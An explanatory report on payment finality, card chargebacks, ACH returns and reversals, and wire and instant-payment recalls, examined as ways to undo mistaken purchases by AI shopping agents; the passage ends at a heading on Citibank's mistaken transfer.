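# Settlement delays, chargebacks and reversal windows as buffers against errors in AI agent transactions

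## What makes a payment final, and why might a delay help?

Payment finality is the point after which the payment system's rules don't let anyone cancel or reverse a transfer. Some systems make a transfer final within seconds, while others leave it open to reversal for days or months. Before a transfer is final, the system's rules may offer a way to correct a mistaken payment. Afterwards, the payer mostly depends on the recipient's willingness to return the money, or on a court.

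The difference matters more now that AI agents can spend money. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, here including payments, without a person approving each step. In *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, CBS News reported that Amazon's assistant Rufus can track a product's price and buy the product once the price falls to a set level. CBS News also described how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a slot for $30,000, which he could not afford. A delay before a payment becomes final might give people like him time to notice an agent's error and undo it, depending on the kind of delay and who has the power to use it.

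### From instruction to finality

In an example with a smaller purchase, an office manager tells an agent to order 10 printer cartridges at $40 each, but the agent orders 100. The office pays $4,000 instead of $400. The supplier is honest and ships all 100.

A payment begins with an instruction, which the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) calls a payment order in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*. The CPMI is a group of central banks that sets standards for payment systems, and its vocabulary is the standard one. The payer usually sends the order, but in some systems the payee does, as when a shop submits a card payment.

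The next step is authorisation, the payer's consent to the payment, given either directly or through a person or system allowed to act for them. The manager gave a general consent when she set up the agent, and the agent then consented to this particular payment on her behalf. Banks also authenticate the message by verifying where it came from and checking that nobody altered it on the way. The cartridge order passes because the message came from the agent unaltered and the account holds enough money. A spending limit of $500 would have stopped the order at this stage, but a limit catches only errors large enough to exceed it.

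The next step is clearing, in which the banks, or a clearing house between them, transmit and reconcile the payment and sometimes confirm it. They may also net it against other payments. If the office's bank owes the supplier's bank $4,000 and the supplier's bank owes it $3,000 on other business, one transfer of $1,000 covers both. Reconciliation means comparing two sets of records to see whether they match. Here they match because the supplier and the bank both have $4,000 on file. The number 10 appears only in the manager's request, which neither has seen.

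Settlement is the transfer that discharges what one party owes another. Gross systems settle each payment individually and for its full value, while net systems settle the net amount owed at the end of a cycle. A payment often becomes final when it settles, but settlement and finality are separate concepts. The CPMI defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer and calls it "a legally defined moment". Finding out when a payment became final therefore requires reading a law or a rulebook, because the balance on a customer's screen does not show it.

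Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks, settles each payment immediately, and the payment is then final, according to *Appendix B*, the glossary to US bank regulators' booklet on wholesale payment systems. A provisional transfer also moves the money, but it is not final yet because one or more parties keep a right, by law or agreement, to revoke it.

Finality protects the recipient. A supplier can ship the goods at once if it knows that nobody can take back the $4,000. Financial regulators want early finality for a similar reason. In its *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), the Reserve Bank of Australia tells central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to complete final settlement by the end of the intended day. It warns that waiting until the next business day can create credit problems.

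No one checks at any stage whether the agent bought what the manager wanted. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue in *RAILS* that an agent can hold valid authorisation and make a valid payment to an honest merchant who delivers exactly what the agent asked for, and the user can still be harmed because the agent asked for the wrong thing. They therefore separate authorisation (whether the agent was allowed to act) from performance (whether the action fulfilled the task), and hold that payment establishes neither. They work for a company that proposes its own protocol for checking performance, so they have an interest in stressing this gap. The cartridge order still supports their argument, because every check confirms that the payment is genuine and none catches the error.

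### Tight and loose coupling

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed an influential account of why time between steps matters. Four failures, each easy to handle alone, had combined to melt about half of the reactor's core. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he classed systems by their interactive complexity and coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts tend to affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. In a tightly coupled process, there is so little slack between steps that one forces the next before anyone can intervene. *Complexity, Coupling, and Catastrophe* (2010), an engineer's summary of the book, describes such processes as ones that "cannot wait or stand by until attended to".

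Perrow later condensed the contrast into a table for an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*. In substance it runs as follows.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Processing cannot wait | Processing can wait |
| Sequence | Steps follow one fixed order | The order can change |
| Method | Only one way reaches the goal | Other ways exist |
| Slack | Little spare supply, equipment or staff | Spare resources are possible |
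| Buffers | Only those that designers put in | Others turn up by chance |
| Substitution | Limited, and planned in advance | Substitutes turn up by chance |

Instant, irreversible payments are at the tight end. One example is x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets software pay for online services with blockchain money. According to *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for refundable payments by agents, x402 suits small purchases of data and computing but does not work well when an agent buys something real. If the office paid for its cartridges this way, it could not delay the payment, and it could get a refund only if the supplier agreed.

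Now suppose the payment stays open for three days and the office may revoke it. The agent has already made its mistake, but the manager can inspect the order before the loss becomes unavoidable. A pause between payment and finality is slack in this sense, because it provides spare time between an error and its irreversible consequence. Perrow's example of a loosely coupled organisation is a university, which can "retract or delay a mistaken decision", and there the power to retract matters as much as the delay.

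His point about buffers applies directly to fast payments. In a loosely coupled system, people often find slack that nobody planned, such as the time a cheque spends in the post, while a tightly coupled system has only the buffers its designers built in. As payments speed up, the unplanned delays disappear, and anyone who wants a delay has to add it deliberately.

The rest of Perrow's theory fits the cartridge order less well. He reserved the term "normal accident" for failures in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and the order is not complex. It is closer to his example of a dam, where one part fails, anyone can understand the failure, and tight coupling prevents people from containing it. The order would become part of a complex system if the supplier's software responded by buying more cartridges from a wholesaler, and the wholesaler's software then raised its prices.

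Perrow counted banking among the systems his theory covers. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he wrote that tight coupling let failures cascade in the 2008 financial crisis, though he stressed that people had ignored years of warnings. But in *Accidents, Normal*, he observed that the computer faults of the year 2000 stayed isolated, including those in cash machines and credit card systems. His work therefore gives good reason to examine the slack around a single payment, but much weaker reason to predict that one agent's error will spread through the financial system.

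Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that Perrow considered only one engineering solution, redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices. They accept his warning that such devices can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant. But they list decoupling among the more effective alternatives. Their example is air traffic control, which keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers can correct a mistake before it affects safety. A delay before a payment becomes final would serve roughly the same purpose by leaving time to correct an error.

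Both kinds of spacing have drawbacks. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommended splitting tightly coupled systems into units with monitored links between them, but conceded that this would make them less efficient. In the cartridge order, much of that burden falls on the supplier. If he must wait three days for the payment to become final, he either ships late or ships at his own risk. As in the Fermi accident, a safeguard can also fail in ways of its own. For instance, a buyer can reverse the payment and keep the goods.

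### Three kinds of delay

People use the word "delay" for three arrangements that give the payer very different powers.

A hold is a deliberate pause before a bank or other provider carries out a payment. Its terms determine whether the payer, the payer's bank or the company that runs the agent can use it. Suppose the office's bank holds large payments overnight and lets the customer cancel them. The manager opens her banking app that evening, sees $4,000 where she expected $400, and stops the payment. The money never leaves the account, so nobody has to recover it. She still has to correct the order with the supplier, who may have started packing.

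A settlement lag is the time between agreeing a transaction and settling it. The CPMI measures the lag in a transfer system from the moment the system accepts the transfer order. Banks can use this time to net payments against one another and gather the money they will owe. The lag does not by itself give the payer or payee a right to cancel.

A settlement lag achieves little by itself, as the cartridge order shows. Suppose the agent orders on Monday, the payment system accepts the payment order at once, and settlement takes place on Wednesday. The manager spots the error on Tuesday, while the $4,000 is still in the office's account. If the system's rules make an accepted payment order irrevocable, she cannot stop the payment, and the supplier receives the money two days later than he would have with an instant payment. Emptying the account would not help, because the office would then be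 in default and still owe the money. She can ask the supplier to cancel, but she could also do that after an instant payment, and his answer would probably depend on whether the cartridges had shipped. The lag helps her only if a rule or contract lets her revoke the payment order before Wednesday.

A reversal window begins after payment. The supplier has the money, but a rule or contract allows someone to take it back within a set period. Often a bank does this rather than the payer. The cardholder's bank starts a chargeback, which reverses a card payment. In the US Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network for transfers between bank accounts, a return usually comes from the bank that received the payment. The manager would have to take her complaint to a bank, which would decide whether the rules cover it.

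A shop's returns policy may leave the customer in the same position as a reversal window would, but it does not reverse the original payment. The US retailer Target treats purchases by its shopping agent as authorised by the customer but still accepts returns under its ordinary policy, as Thubron reported in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. If the office returns 90 cartridges under such a policy, the supplier refunds up to $3,600 in a second payment, and the first payment remains final. If a bank instead reverses the original payment, the debt that settlement discharged may revive, and the supplier could still claim the price of 100 cartridges unless the purchase contract is also undone.

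### When a delay can undo an error

These arrangements can help the office only if someone notices the error while the payment can still be stopped or reversed. Detection time is the time between an error and the moment when someone able to act on it notices it. If the office has three days to act but the manager learns of the mistake on the fifth, when ten times the expected number of boxes arrives, the delay doesn't help. Delegation makes timely detection harder because people use agents to avoid watching each purchase. Target's terms nevertheless make users responsible for reviewing what the agent does and for "promptly notifying" Target and the agent of activity outside the permissions they gave, according to the text that Wilkins quoted in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*.

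Someone must then have both the right and the means to reverse the payment. The right has to cover this kind of error, which is doubtful when the payer authorised the agent and the agent misunderstood. The Utah broadcaster KSL reported in *Your AI can shop for you* that several large banks have warned that customers may have to pay such charges. The money must also be recoverable, whether from the payer's account, from a third party holding it in escrow, or from a recipient or bank that can be made to pay. Noticing a mistake within a minute doesn't help a manager who has no right to revoke the payment, and a valid claim is worth little if the supplier has spent the money and closed his business.

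## How do card chargebacks and bank-debit returns undo a payment?

Card payments and bank debits usually settle within days, but the payer's bank can often take the money back weeks or months later, through a chargeback on a card network or a return on the ACH. Neither needs the seller's agreement, because the seller's bank has accepted network rules that require it to return the money first and then recover it from the seller.

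In the United States, federal regulations determine what a bank owes its own customer, while network rules determine what that bank can recover from the seller's bank. Because the deadlines differ, a customer may still have a legal claim on her bank after the network stops letting the bank take the money back, or the network may still allow a chargeback after her legal claim has lapsed.

### A card dispute, step by step

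Suppose a woman orders 10 printer cartridges for her home, pays $400 by credit card, and tells her bank that the parcel never arrived. The dispute involves her, the merchant, the bank that issued her card (the issuer), the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the card network between the two banks. The table follows the $400 through Mastercard's procedure, based largely on descriptions for merchants by two payment companies, payabl. and Adyen.

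| Stage | What happens | Who is out of pocket |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The cardholder disputes the charge, and the issuer credits her account or lets her withhold payment | The issuer |
| Chargeback | Mastercard credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, which takes the money from the merchant | The merchant |
| Second presentment | The merchant sends evidence, and Mastercard moves the money back to the acquirer | The issuer, unless it withdraws the cardholder's credit |
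| Pre-arbitration | The issuer sends further evidence, and the merchant accepts the loss or refuses | The issuer, until the merchant accepts |
| Arbitration | Mastercard decides who bears the loss | The loser |

Making the claim puts little burden on the cardholder. Under Regulation Z, the US rule on credit card disputes, she does not have to complain to the merchant first, and she can withhold the $400 while the issuer investigates. The issuer may not try to collect the disputed sum or report her as delinquent for withholding it, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. The issuer can choose whether to credit her account temporarily.

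The merchant loses the $400 before anyone has considered its side. It also pays a fee on every chargeback, whether it wins or loses, according to ChargebackStop, a firm that sells dispute services. If it sent the cartridges, it has lost those too. Some merchants can settle first. ServiceNow's *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*, a guide to software for banks, describes a 72-hour period in which the merchant and cardholder can resolve the matter before Mastercard proceeds with the chargeback.

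To contest the chargeback, the merchant resubmits the payment with evidence, such as a courier's record of delivery. If the issuer finds the evidence unconvincing, it has 45 days to open pre-arbitration, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Process*. The merchant can then pay the chargeback and an additional fee, or refuse. If it refuses, the issuer has 10 days to drop the claim or ask Mastercard to arbitrate. The loser pays $500 in fees, which is more than the cartridges cost, so either side may abandon a claim this small even if it believes it would win.

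Chargeflow's *Visa Chargeback Dispute Rules, Fees & Time Limits (2026 Playbook)* describes one route for Visa disputes about fraud and card authorisation, called Allocation, and another for processing errors and consumer complaints, called Collaboration. Under Allocation, Visa's system assigns liability as soon as the issuer files, so an acquirer that disagrees has to open pre-arbitration itself, according to Chargebacks911's *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide*. Under Collaboration, the two sides exchange evidence before liability is settled. A dispute over the missing cartridges would go through Collaboration.

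Visa allows 30 days for each response and 10 days to file for arbitration, although payment processors give merchants less time. Suppose the cardholder complains 120 days after the purchase. If the merchant's response, the issuer's pre-arbitration filing and the merchant's reply each take the full 30 days, and the arbitration filing takes the full 10, the case reaches arbitration about 220 days after the purchase.

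### Legal deadlines and network deadlines

Regulation Z gives the cardholder 60 days from the day the issuer sent the first statement showing the error to send a written notice. The issuer must acknowledge the notice within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days after receiving it. Once that period ends, the issuer cannot take back a credit it has given, even if it later finds evidence that the charge was correct.

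The regulation covers only certain complaints, which it calls billing errors. They include charges by someone who had no authority to use the card, and goods that arrived late, in the wrong quantity or not at all. A complaint about the quality of goods that the consumer accepted is not a billing error. A quantity is wrong if it differs from what the parties agreed, so it is unclear how the rule treats an order that an agent placed by mistake. Section 1026.12 of Regulation Z separately caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50.

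Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. It also gives the consumer 60 days from the statement to report an error, but she can do so by telephone. Because the money has already left her account, the regulation is stricter about returning it quickly. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* gives the bank 10 business days to investigate. The bank can take up to 45 days, or 90 for a debit card purchase, but in most cases only if it gives her a provisional credit within those first 10 business days that she can spend during the investigation.

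If the bank finds no error, it can take the provisional credit back. It must tell the consumer when it does so, and for the next five business days it must honour cheques and prearranged payments that the credit would have covered, without charging overdraft fees. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that when a consumer denies authorising a transfer, the bank has to prove that the consumer did authorise it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks giving provisional credit late or not at all.

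A consumer's liability under Regulation E depends on how fast she reports a problem. If she loses her card and tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, she is liable for at most $50 of any unauthorised transfers. If she takes longer, the cap rises to $500. Her liability is unlimited for unauthorised transfers that occur after the 60-day period ends, if a timely report would have let the bank prevent them.

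Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorised and incorrect transfers but, unlike Regulation Z's, does not include undelivered goods. A debit cardholder whose parcel never arrives therefore depends mainly on the card network's rules. A business does too, because the error procedures in both regulations protect consumers. The office whose agent ordered 100 cartridges would have to rely on the card network's rules and its contract with the bank.

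The networks generally allow more time than the law. Most Mastercard cardholders have 120 days from the date of a transaction to dispute it, according to Chargebacks911's *Mastercard Chargeback Arbitration*, and Chargeflow gives the same figure for most Visa disputes. SeamlessChex lists a 75-day limit for some Visa categories. If a consumer makes a purchase on 1 March and the statement goes out on 31 March, her legal deadline is 30 May, while a 120-day network limit runs until 29 June. Between those dates, she has no right to an investigation under either regulation, but her bank can still choose to charge the payment back.

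A payment can stay open to dispute for much longer if the merchant promises delivery on a distant date. According to Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language*, published in 2021, customers of an insolvent merchant had 120 days from the last date they expected delivery to dispute a payment, up to a maximum of 540 days after the transaction was processed. Someone who bought a concert ticket a year ahead could therefore recover the price if the promoter became insolvent shortly before the show.

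### Returning an ACH debit

An ACH payment is either a debit or a credit. In a debit, the payee pulls money from the payer's account, as a gym does when it collects a monthly fee. In a credit, the payer pushes money to the payee, as an employer does with wages. In both cases, the bank that receives the instruction is the one that can return it. That is the payer's bank for a debit and the payee's bank for a credit. The payee's bank owes the payer nothing, and its customer may want to keep the money.

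The rules also place more responsibility on the payee in a debit. A business that pulls money needs the account holder's permission and bears the burden of proving it, according to *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) from Nacha, which writes the ACH's rules. The business's bank also guarantees to the payer's bank that the permission exists.

The payer's bank must ordinarily make a return available to the payee's bank by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement, according to Nacha's *Proposed Modifications to the Rules* (2026), which prints the current rules alongside planned changes. For a debit that settles on Monday, the deadline is Wednesday morning. Within this time, the payer's bank can return a debit for almost any reason, such as insufficient funds or a stop-payment order from the customer.

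Businesses have to meet the same deadline even for debits they never authorised. If the office's bank learns on Thursday of an unauthorised debit that settled on Monday, it can return the debit only if the payee's bank agrees. A firm that checks its account once a week will miss the window for most debits.

Consumers have much longer to reverse a debit. The payer's bank can return it until the opening of business on the banking day after the 60th calendar day following settlement, provided the consumer signs a statement that she did not authorise the debit, that she had revoked her permission, or that the debit departed from the terms she had agreed to. A debit qualifies if the payee took the wrong amount or took the money too early. A consumer who agreed to pay $40 and lost $400 can use this right without showing that anyone meant to cheat her.

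Nacha's *Which 60 Days is It?* shows how this period differs from the one in Regulation E. From January to June, a gym takes $50 without permission from a consumer's account on the seventh of each month. Her bank sends the first statement on 31 January, but she opens it only on 5 July. Under Regulation E, the bank owes her $150 for the debits in January, February and March, and she is liable for the later ones because she should have reported the problem by 31 March. Under Nacha's rules, the bank can return only the debits that settled in the previous 60 days, which are the ones from May and June.

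Her bank therefore owes her money for three debits that it can no longer return. It can still claim against the gym's bank, which guaranteed that she had authorised them. For a consumer account, Nacha's *Limitation on Warranty Claims* allows such claims for two years after a debit settles, and also covers every debit within 95 days of the first unauthorised one. For a business account, the limit is one year. After 60 days, then, her bank has to recover the money through a claim that the gym's bank can contest, for instance by arguing that she did give permission.

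Within the return period, the payee's bank has few grounds for refusing a return. It can send back, or "dishonour", a return that came late, went to the wrong place or contained data errors. It can't dishonour a return because the customer owed the money, so a merchant with proof of delivery has to pursue the customer directly. The payer's bank can contest a dishonour. Nacha's *Request for Comment/Request for Information* (2026) counted about 337,000 dishonoured returns in 2025, worth $634.5 million, and about 89,000 contested dishonours, worth $336.8 million.

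In May 2026, Nacha proposed speeding up eight kinds of return, starting in September 2028. They make up about 35% of returns and include duplicate debits and payments the customer told the bank to stop. The payer's bank would have to send them by the close of the first banking day after settlement, about nine and a half hours earlier than now. Nacha argues that computer systems can decide these returns without human judgement, and that payees could act sooner. The proposal would keep the 60-day period, which matters most to a consumer who notices an error only when a statement arrives.

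### Reversing an ACH credit

Suppose the office's bookkeeper owes the supplier $400 but sends $4,000 through the ACH by mistake. The office's bank cannot return its own payment, but it can send a reversal, which is a new entry that pulls the money back out of the supplier's account.

Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* requires the reversal to reach the recipient's bank within five banking days after the original payment settled. The sender may reverse a duplicate payment, a payment to the wrong recipient or for the wrong amount, a debit that went out too early, or a credit that went out too late. According to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, the sender must act within 24 hours of discovering the error and must reverse the full amount. The office would therefore take back all $4,000 and send a correct payment of $400.

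A sender may not reverse a payment because of a change of mind or a failure to provide the money for the original payment. If a sender reverses a payment for a reason that isn't permitted, the recipient's bank can return the reversal within two banking days if the recipient is a business, or within about 60 days if a consumer complains. These limits protect people who have already spent their wages or shipped their goods, but they also mean the sender can correct only mechanical mistakes that show up soon after payment.

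Even a proper reversal may fail. Increase's *ACH reversals* explains that the network treats a reversal as an ordinary transfer, which the recipient's bank can return. Nacha confirms that that bank has no duty to process the reversal and may return it for insufficient funds. If the supplier has emptied or closed the account, the office recovers nothing through this procedure.

The office's bank can also ask the supplier's bank to send the money back. The supplier's bank may refuse, but must reply within 10 banking days.

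Some mistaken credits are returned without a reversal. If the account number belongs to no one, the receiving bank must return the payment by the opening of business on the second banking day after settlement. If a recipient notices money that is not theirs and declines it, their bank must return it unless the account no longer holds enough, the law forbids the return or the bank has its own claim on the money. An agent that pays a nonexistent account may therefore do less harm than one that pays a real stranger.

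A payer can still undo a debit when the payee's account is empty, because the payee's bank has to honour a valid return and, if solvent, can cover it. The bank then has to recover the loss from its customer. Nacha's *Limitation of Warranty Claims* (2021) notes that banks in this position often have a contractual right to charge the sum to the business that started the debit.

### Who carries the risk before finality

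The card networks place acquirers in the same position. An acquirer pays the merchant soon after the sale, but for months afterwards the issuer may demand the money back. If the merchant has failed by then, the acquirer bears the loss. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Visa reported a large increase in disputes over goods and services that insolvent merchants had not delivered.

Acquirers limit this risk by holding back a share of a merchant's takings, called a reserve, for a set period and using it to pay for chargebacks. Suppose a furniture shop sells $100,000 of goods a month, and its acquirer keeps 10% of each sale for six months. The reserve reaches $60,000 after six months and stays there, because new deductions replace the sums released. If the shop then fails without delivering $200,000 of furniture that customers have paid for, the acquirer could still lose $140,000.

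The acquirer would lose far less on a café, where customers receive their coffee as they pay. Merchants that take payment long before delivery can therefore expect larger reserves. An acquirer may also delay payouts until the goods ship, raise its fees, or stop serving a merchant that has too many disputes.

Banks control risk on the ACH in similar ways. They must set exposure limits, which cap the value of the debits and credits that each business may send over a given period. Unauthorised debits may not exceed 0.5% of the entries a business sends. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024) also mentions holding funds or delaying shipment. It argues that these measures are more effective when returns are prompt, because the business is alerted while it can still act.

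These arrangements let a payment settle quickly and still be reversed later. The buyer does not have to wait for the goods, and the merchant usually gets most of the money within days. In exchange, the merchant gives up some working capital, and the intermediaries charge for the risk they carry. Honest buyers probably pay part of that cost through higher prices. If a payment system offered the same reversal period without a reserve, or without a bank that had agreed to pay, the buyer could not be sure of getting the money back.

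### Chargebacks by buyers who received their orders

Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, when the total was therefore about 79 million (Visa, 2026). Visa published these figures when announcing products that help banks and merchants handle disputes, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the growth. The figures also don't show whether disputes grew faster than card purchases, or how many were dishonest.

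Some chargebacks come from buyers who received what they ordered but want their money back. The payments industry calls this friendly fraud or first-party fraud. A buyer who received the 10 cartridges can claim that they never came, or that someone else used her card. A cardholder may also make such a claim by honest mistake, for instance when she does not recognise a merchant's name on her statement.

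Issuers have limited reason to examine disputes closely. Drawing on a decade at Visa and later work as a payments consultant, Mekkaoui argues in *Fraudster or not?* that issuers value their cardholders' satisfaction and often refund them before the merchant has responded. Visa has put some pressure on issuers too. Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules* describes a $5 fee per excess dispute for US issuers whose ratio of disputes to sales is more than 150% of the regional average.

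The networks respond mainly by letting merchants use a customer's purchase history as evidence. Under Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0, a merchant can overturn a fraud claim by producing records of earlier undisputed purchases that share identifiers with the disputed one, such as the device or internet address. If the same laptop was used for two earlier cartridge orders that drew no complaint, a stranger probably did not place the third. Since April 2026, merchants have also been able to share this evidence through Order Insight, a Visa service that shows purchase details to cardholders' banks and may prevent a dispute. Mastercard's equivalent is First-Party Trust.

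European rules on strong customer authentication deal with the problem earlier by having shoppers confirm their identity when they pay. The issuer bears the loss from fraud on an authenticated payment. Authentication blocks many claims that a stranger used the card, but it does not help against a real customer who falsely claims that the goods never arrived.

Evidence of this kind favours merchants that collect a lot of data. Mekkaoui expects large platforms to benefit and smaller shops to struggle because they did not record the right details before the sale. A new customer also has no purchase history to compare. The method tests only whether the cardholder was probably the buyer, so it offers little defence against a complaint about delivery or quantity.

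Purchases by AI agents may weaken the comparison further. If an agent runs on its provider's servers instead of the customer's laptop, the device and internet address would not match the customer's earlier orders, or would match those of many other customers. According to Mekkaoui, the card networks are starting to attach the agent's identity and the customer's consent to the payment credentials. The issuer would then need to decide whether the agent had acted within its mandate, and Mekkaoui observes that the existing dispute codes were not designed for that question.

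## What can be undone after a wire or an instant payment?

Once a wire or an instant payment is final, the payer's bank has no right to take the money back, unlike with a card payment or a bank debit. It can only ask the recipient's bank to return it, and that bank may refuse. The payer may still be able to sue the recipient, who can owe the money back even though the payment was final.

A wire is an individual transfer from one bank to another, often for a large sum, over a system such as Fedwire. Instant payment systems also handle payments one by one, but they are open to ordinary customers at any hour and deliver the money within seconds. Examples include FedNow, which the Federal Reserve runs; the RTP network, which belongs to a company owned by large US banks; SEPA Instant, for payments in euros; and Faster Payments, in the United Kingdom.

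### Why banks want these payments to be final

If the office wires $4,000 to its supplier, Fedwire moves the money from the office's bank to the supplier's bank through the accounts both banks hold at the Federal Reserve. The supplier's bank then has the money and no longer depends on the office's bank to pay, so it can let the supplier use the $4,000 to pay his wholesaler a minute later.

If the banks settled at the end of the day instead, the supplier's bank would take a risk by letting him spend the money early. If the office's bank failed that afternoon, the supplier's bank would be left with an unpaid claim for the $4,000 he had already spent. Across the banking system, banks wire an estimated $5.4 trillion a day, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022).

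A right to reverse wires would bring back a similar risk, because the supplier's bank might have to return money the supplier had already spent. Card acquirers handle this problem by holding back part of a merchant's revenue. If banks held back even 1% of the money they received by wire, they would tie up $54 billion for each day of the reversal window.

### Cancelling a wire under US law

In the United States, wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. Regulation J, a federal rule, applies Article 4A to FedNow payments too (Federal Reserve Banks, *Operating Circular 8*, 2024).

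Under Section 4A-211, a payer's ability to cancel a payment order depends on whether a bank has accepted it. New York's version appears in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025). The office's bank accepts the order by sending the payment on. The supplier's bank usually accepts it by receiving the money or crediting the supplier.

The office can cancel the order without anyone's consent until its bank accepts it, but must tell the bank early enough to give it a reasonable opportunity to act. If the office and the bank have agreed on a way to verify messages, the cancellation must normally pass that check too. A manager who schedules a wire on Monday for Wednesday can stop it on Tuesday, provided the bank has not already sent it. With an instant payment, the bank may accept the order within seconds, before she has time to cancel.

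After the bank accepts the payment order, the office can cancel it only if the bank agrees or the payment system's rules allow cancellation without the bank's agreement. If the bank has already sent the payment on, it must also cancel its own order to the next bank, and so on down the chain to the supplier's bank.

Once the supplier's bank has accepted the payment, a cancellation can take effect only if the order was unauthorised or if a sender, by mistake, issued a duplicate payment, paid someone who was not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was entitled to. A payment system cannot add to this list through its own rules.

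A bookkeeper who owes a supplier $400 and wires $4,000 has made one of the listed mistakes, so the supplier's bank may agree to cancel the payment, but it doesn't have to. If it agrees, it has to recover the money from its own customer, and can do so only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. The sender must normally cover any loss and legal fees that the cancellation causes the bank, even if the attempt fails. This reduces the bank's risk, but the bank still has little to gain from a dispute with its customer.

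The agent's order for 100 cartridges fits the list in section 4A-211 less well. The supplier charged $4,000 for what the agent ordered. If that contract binds the office, the supplier was entitled to the full sum, and the payment was neither a duplicate nor sent to the wrong person. Under section 4A-211, the amount the recipient was owed matters more than the amount the payer meant to pay.

### Errors that the payer's bank should have caught

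The payer's intention does matter under section 4A-205, which covers payments to the wrong recipient, payments larger than the sender intended, and accidental duplicates (New York State Senate, *Erroneous Payment Orders*, 2014). But the section applies only if the customer and the bank used a security procedure for detecting errors. They must have agreed on the procedure, which may check the content of an order as well as who sent it (New York State Senate, *Security Procedure*, 2014).

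Suppose the office has agreed to mark wires under $1,000 with one code and larger wires with another. The bookkeeper means to send the supplier $400 and uses the code for small payments, but types $4,000. The bank should notice the mismatch, but it ignores the code and sends the money. If the office can prove that it followed the procedure and that the bank would have found the error by following it too, the office doesn't have to pay the extra $3,600, and the bank can try to recover that sum from the supplier.

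The office must take ordinary care to discover the error once the bank has notified it of the payment. It must then report the error within a reasonable time, and no later than 90 days after the notification. If it reports late, it owes the bank any loss the bank can prove the delay caused, up to the amount of the order, but it does not automatically lose its protection. For instance, the bank might show that it could have recovered the $3,600 in the first week, before the supplier went out of business.

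This protection can last much longer than the five banking days a sender has to reverse an ACH credit. The payment to the supplier stays final, and the loss moves from the office to the bank that failed to check. The protection would not have helped if the bookkeeper had used the code for large payments, because the bank would have had no mismatch to notice. An agent that deliberately orders 100 cartridges and pays for 100 would probably choose the matching code too.

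### Asking for an instant payment back

The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) allow 20 seconds for a payment to settle or fail. During that time, FedNow checks the message, sends it to the recipient's bank to accept or reject, and, if the bank accepts, moves the money between the banks' accounts. Each bank starts with a limit of $100,000 per payment and can choose to raise it to as much as $10 million. FedNow rejects any message dated for the future, so a bank that wants to give its customer until the next day to reconsider must hold the order before submitting it.

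The recipient's bank can accept a payment, reject it, or accept it without immediately crediting its customer. It may use the last option if its screening software suggests that the customer might not be entitled or permitted to receive the money. The payment between the banks is still final, but the recipient's bank gains time to investigate. By midnight Eastern Time on the next business day, it must release the money to the customer or return it, unless the law might forbid both. The payer has no right to cancel the payment during this pause.

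The payer's bank can try to recover a settled payment by sending a recall request, which FedNow calls a return request. The bank should send the request within 60 days of settlement, unless it is reporting fraud. The recipient's bank can then respond in four ways.

| Answer | Result | Recommended timing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The bank sends back the full amount | By midnight Eastern Time on the next business day |
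| Accept in part | The bank sends back some of the money | The same |
| Refuse | The recipient keeps the money, and the request ends | The same |
| Pending | The bank investigates | The same for this first reply, then a final answer within 10 business days |

The Federal Reserve Banks strongly recommend these times but do not enforce them. If no answer arrives by the first deadline, the payer's bank may send another request. Any money returned is sent as a new payment, like a shop's refund.

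Under the FedNow procedures, the recipient's bank decides whether to return the money. But the supplier may already have the $4,000 in his account, and his bank needs a legal or contractual basis, or his permission, to take it out. In an honest dispute over how many cartridges the office ordered, the bank would probably ask him first. If he says no, the recall request is likely to fail, however quickly the office sent it.

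On FedNow, the payer's bank can also send up to $1 before the main payment to check that the account exists and belongs to the right person. This may reveal a wrong account number, but not a wrong amount.

The operators of other instant systems set their own time limits and recall procedures, so FedNow's figures do not apply to them. Breeden said in *Talking ’bout next generation*, a speech on the Bank of England's plans for retail payments, that Faster Payments has offered instant transfers around the clock since 2008 and that its successor needs to support payments by AI agents. Fast settlement does not rule out other protections, such as deliberate holds by the payer's bank or schemes that reimburse fraud victims.

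### Citibank's $894 million mistake

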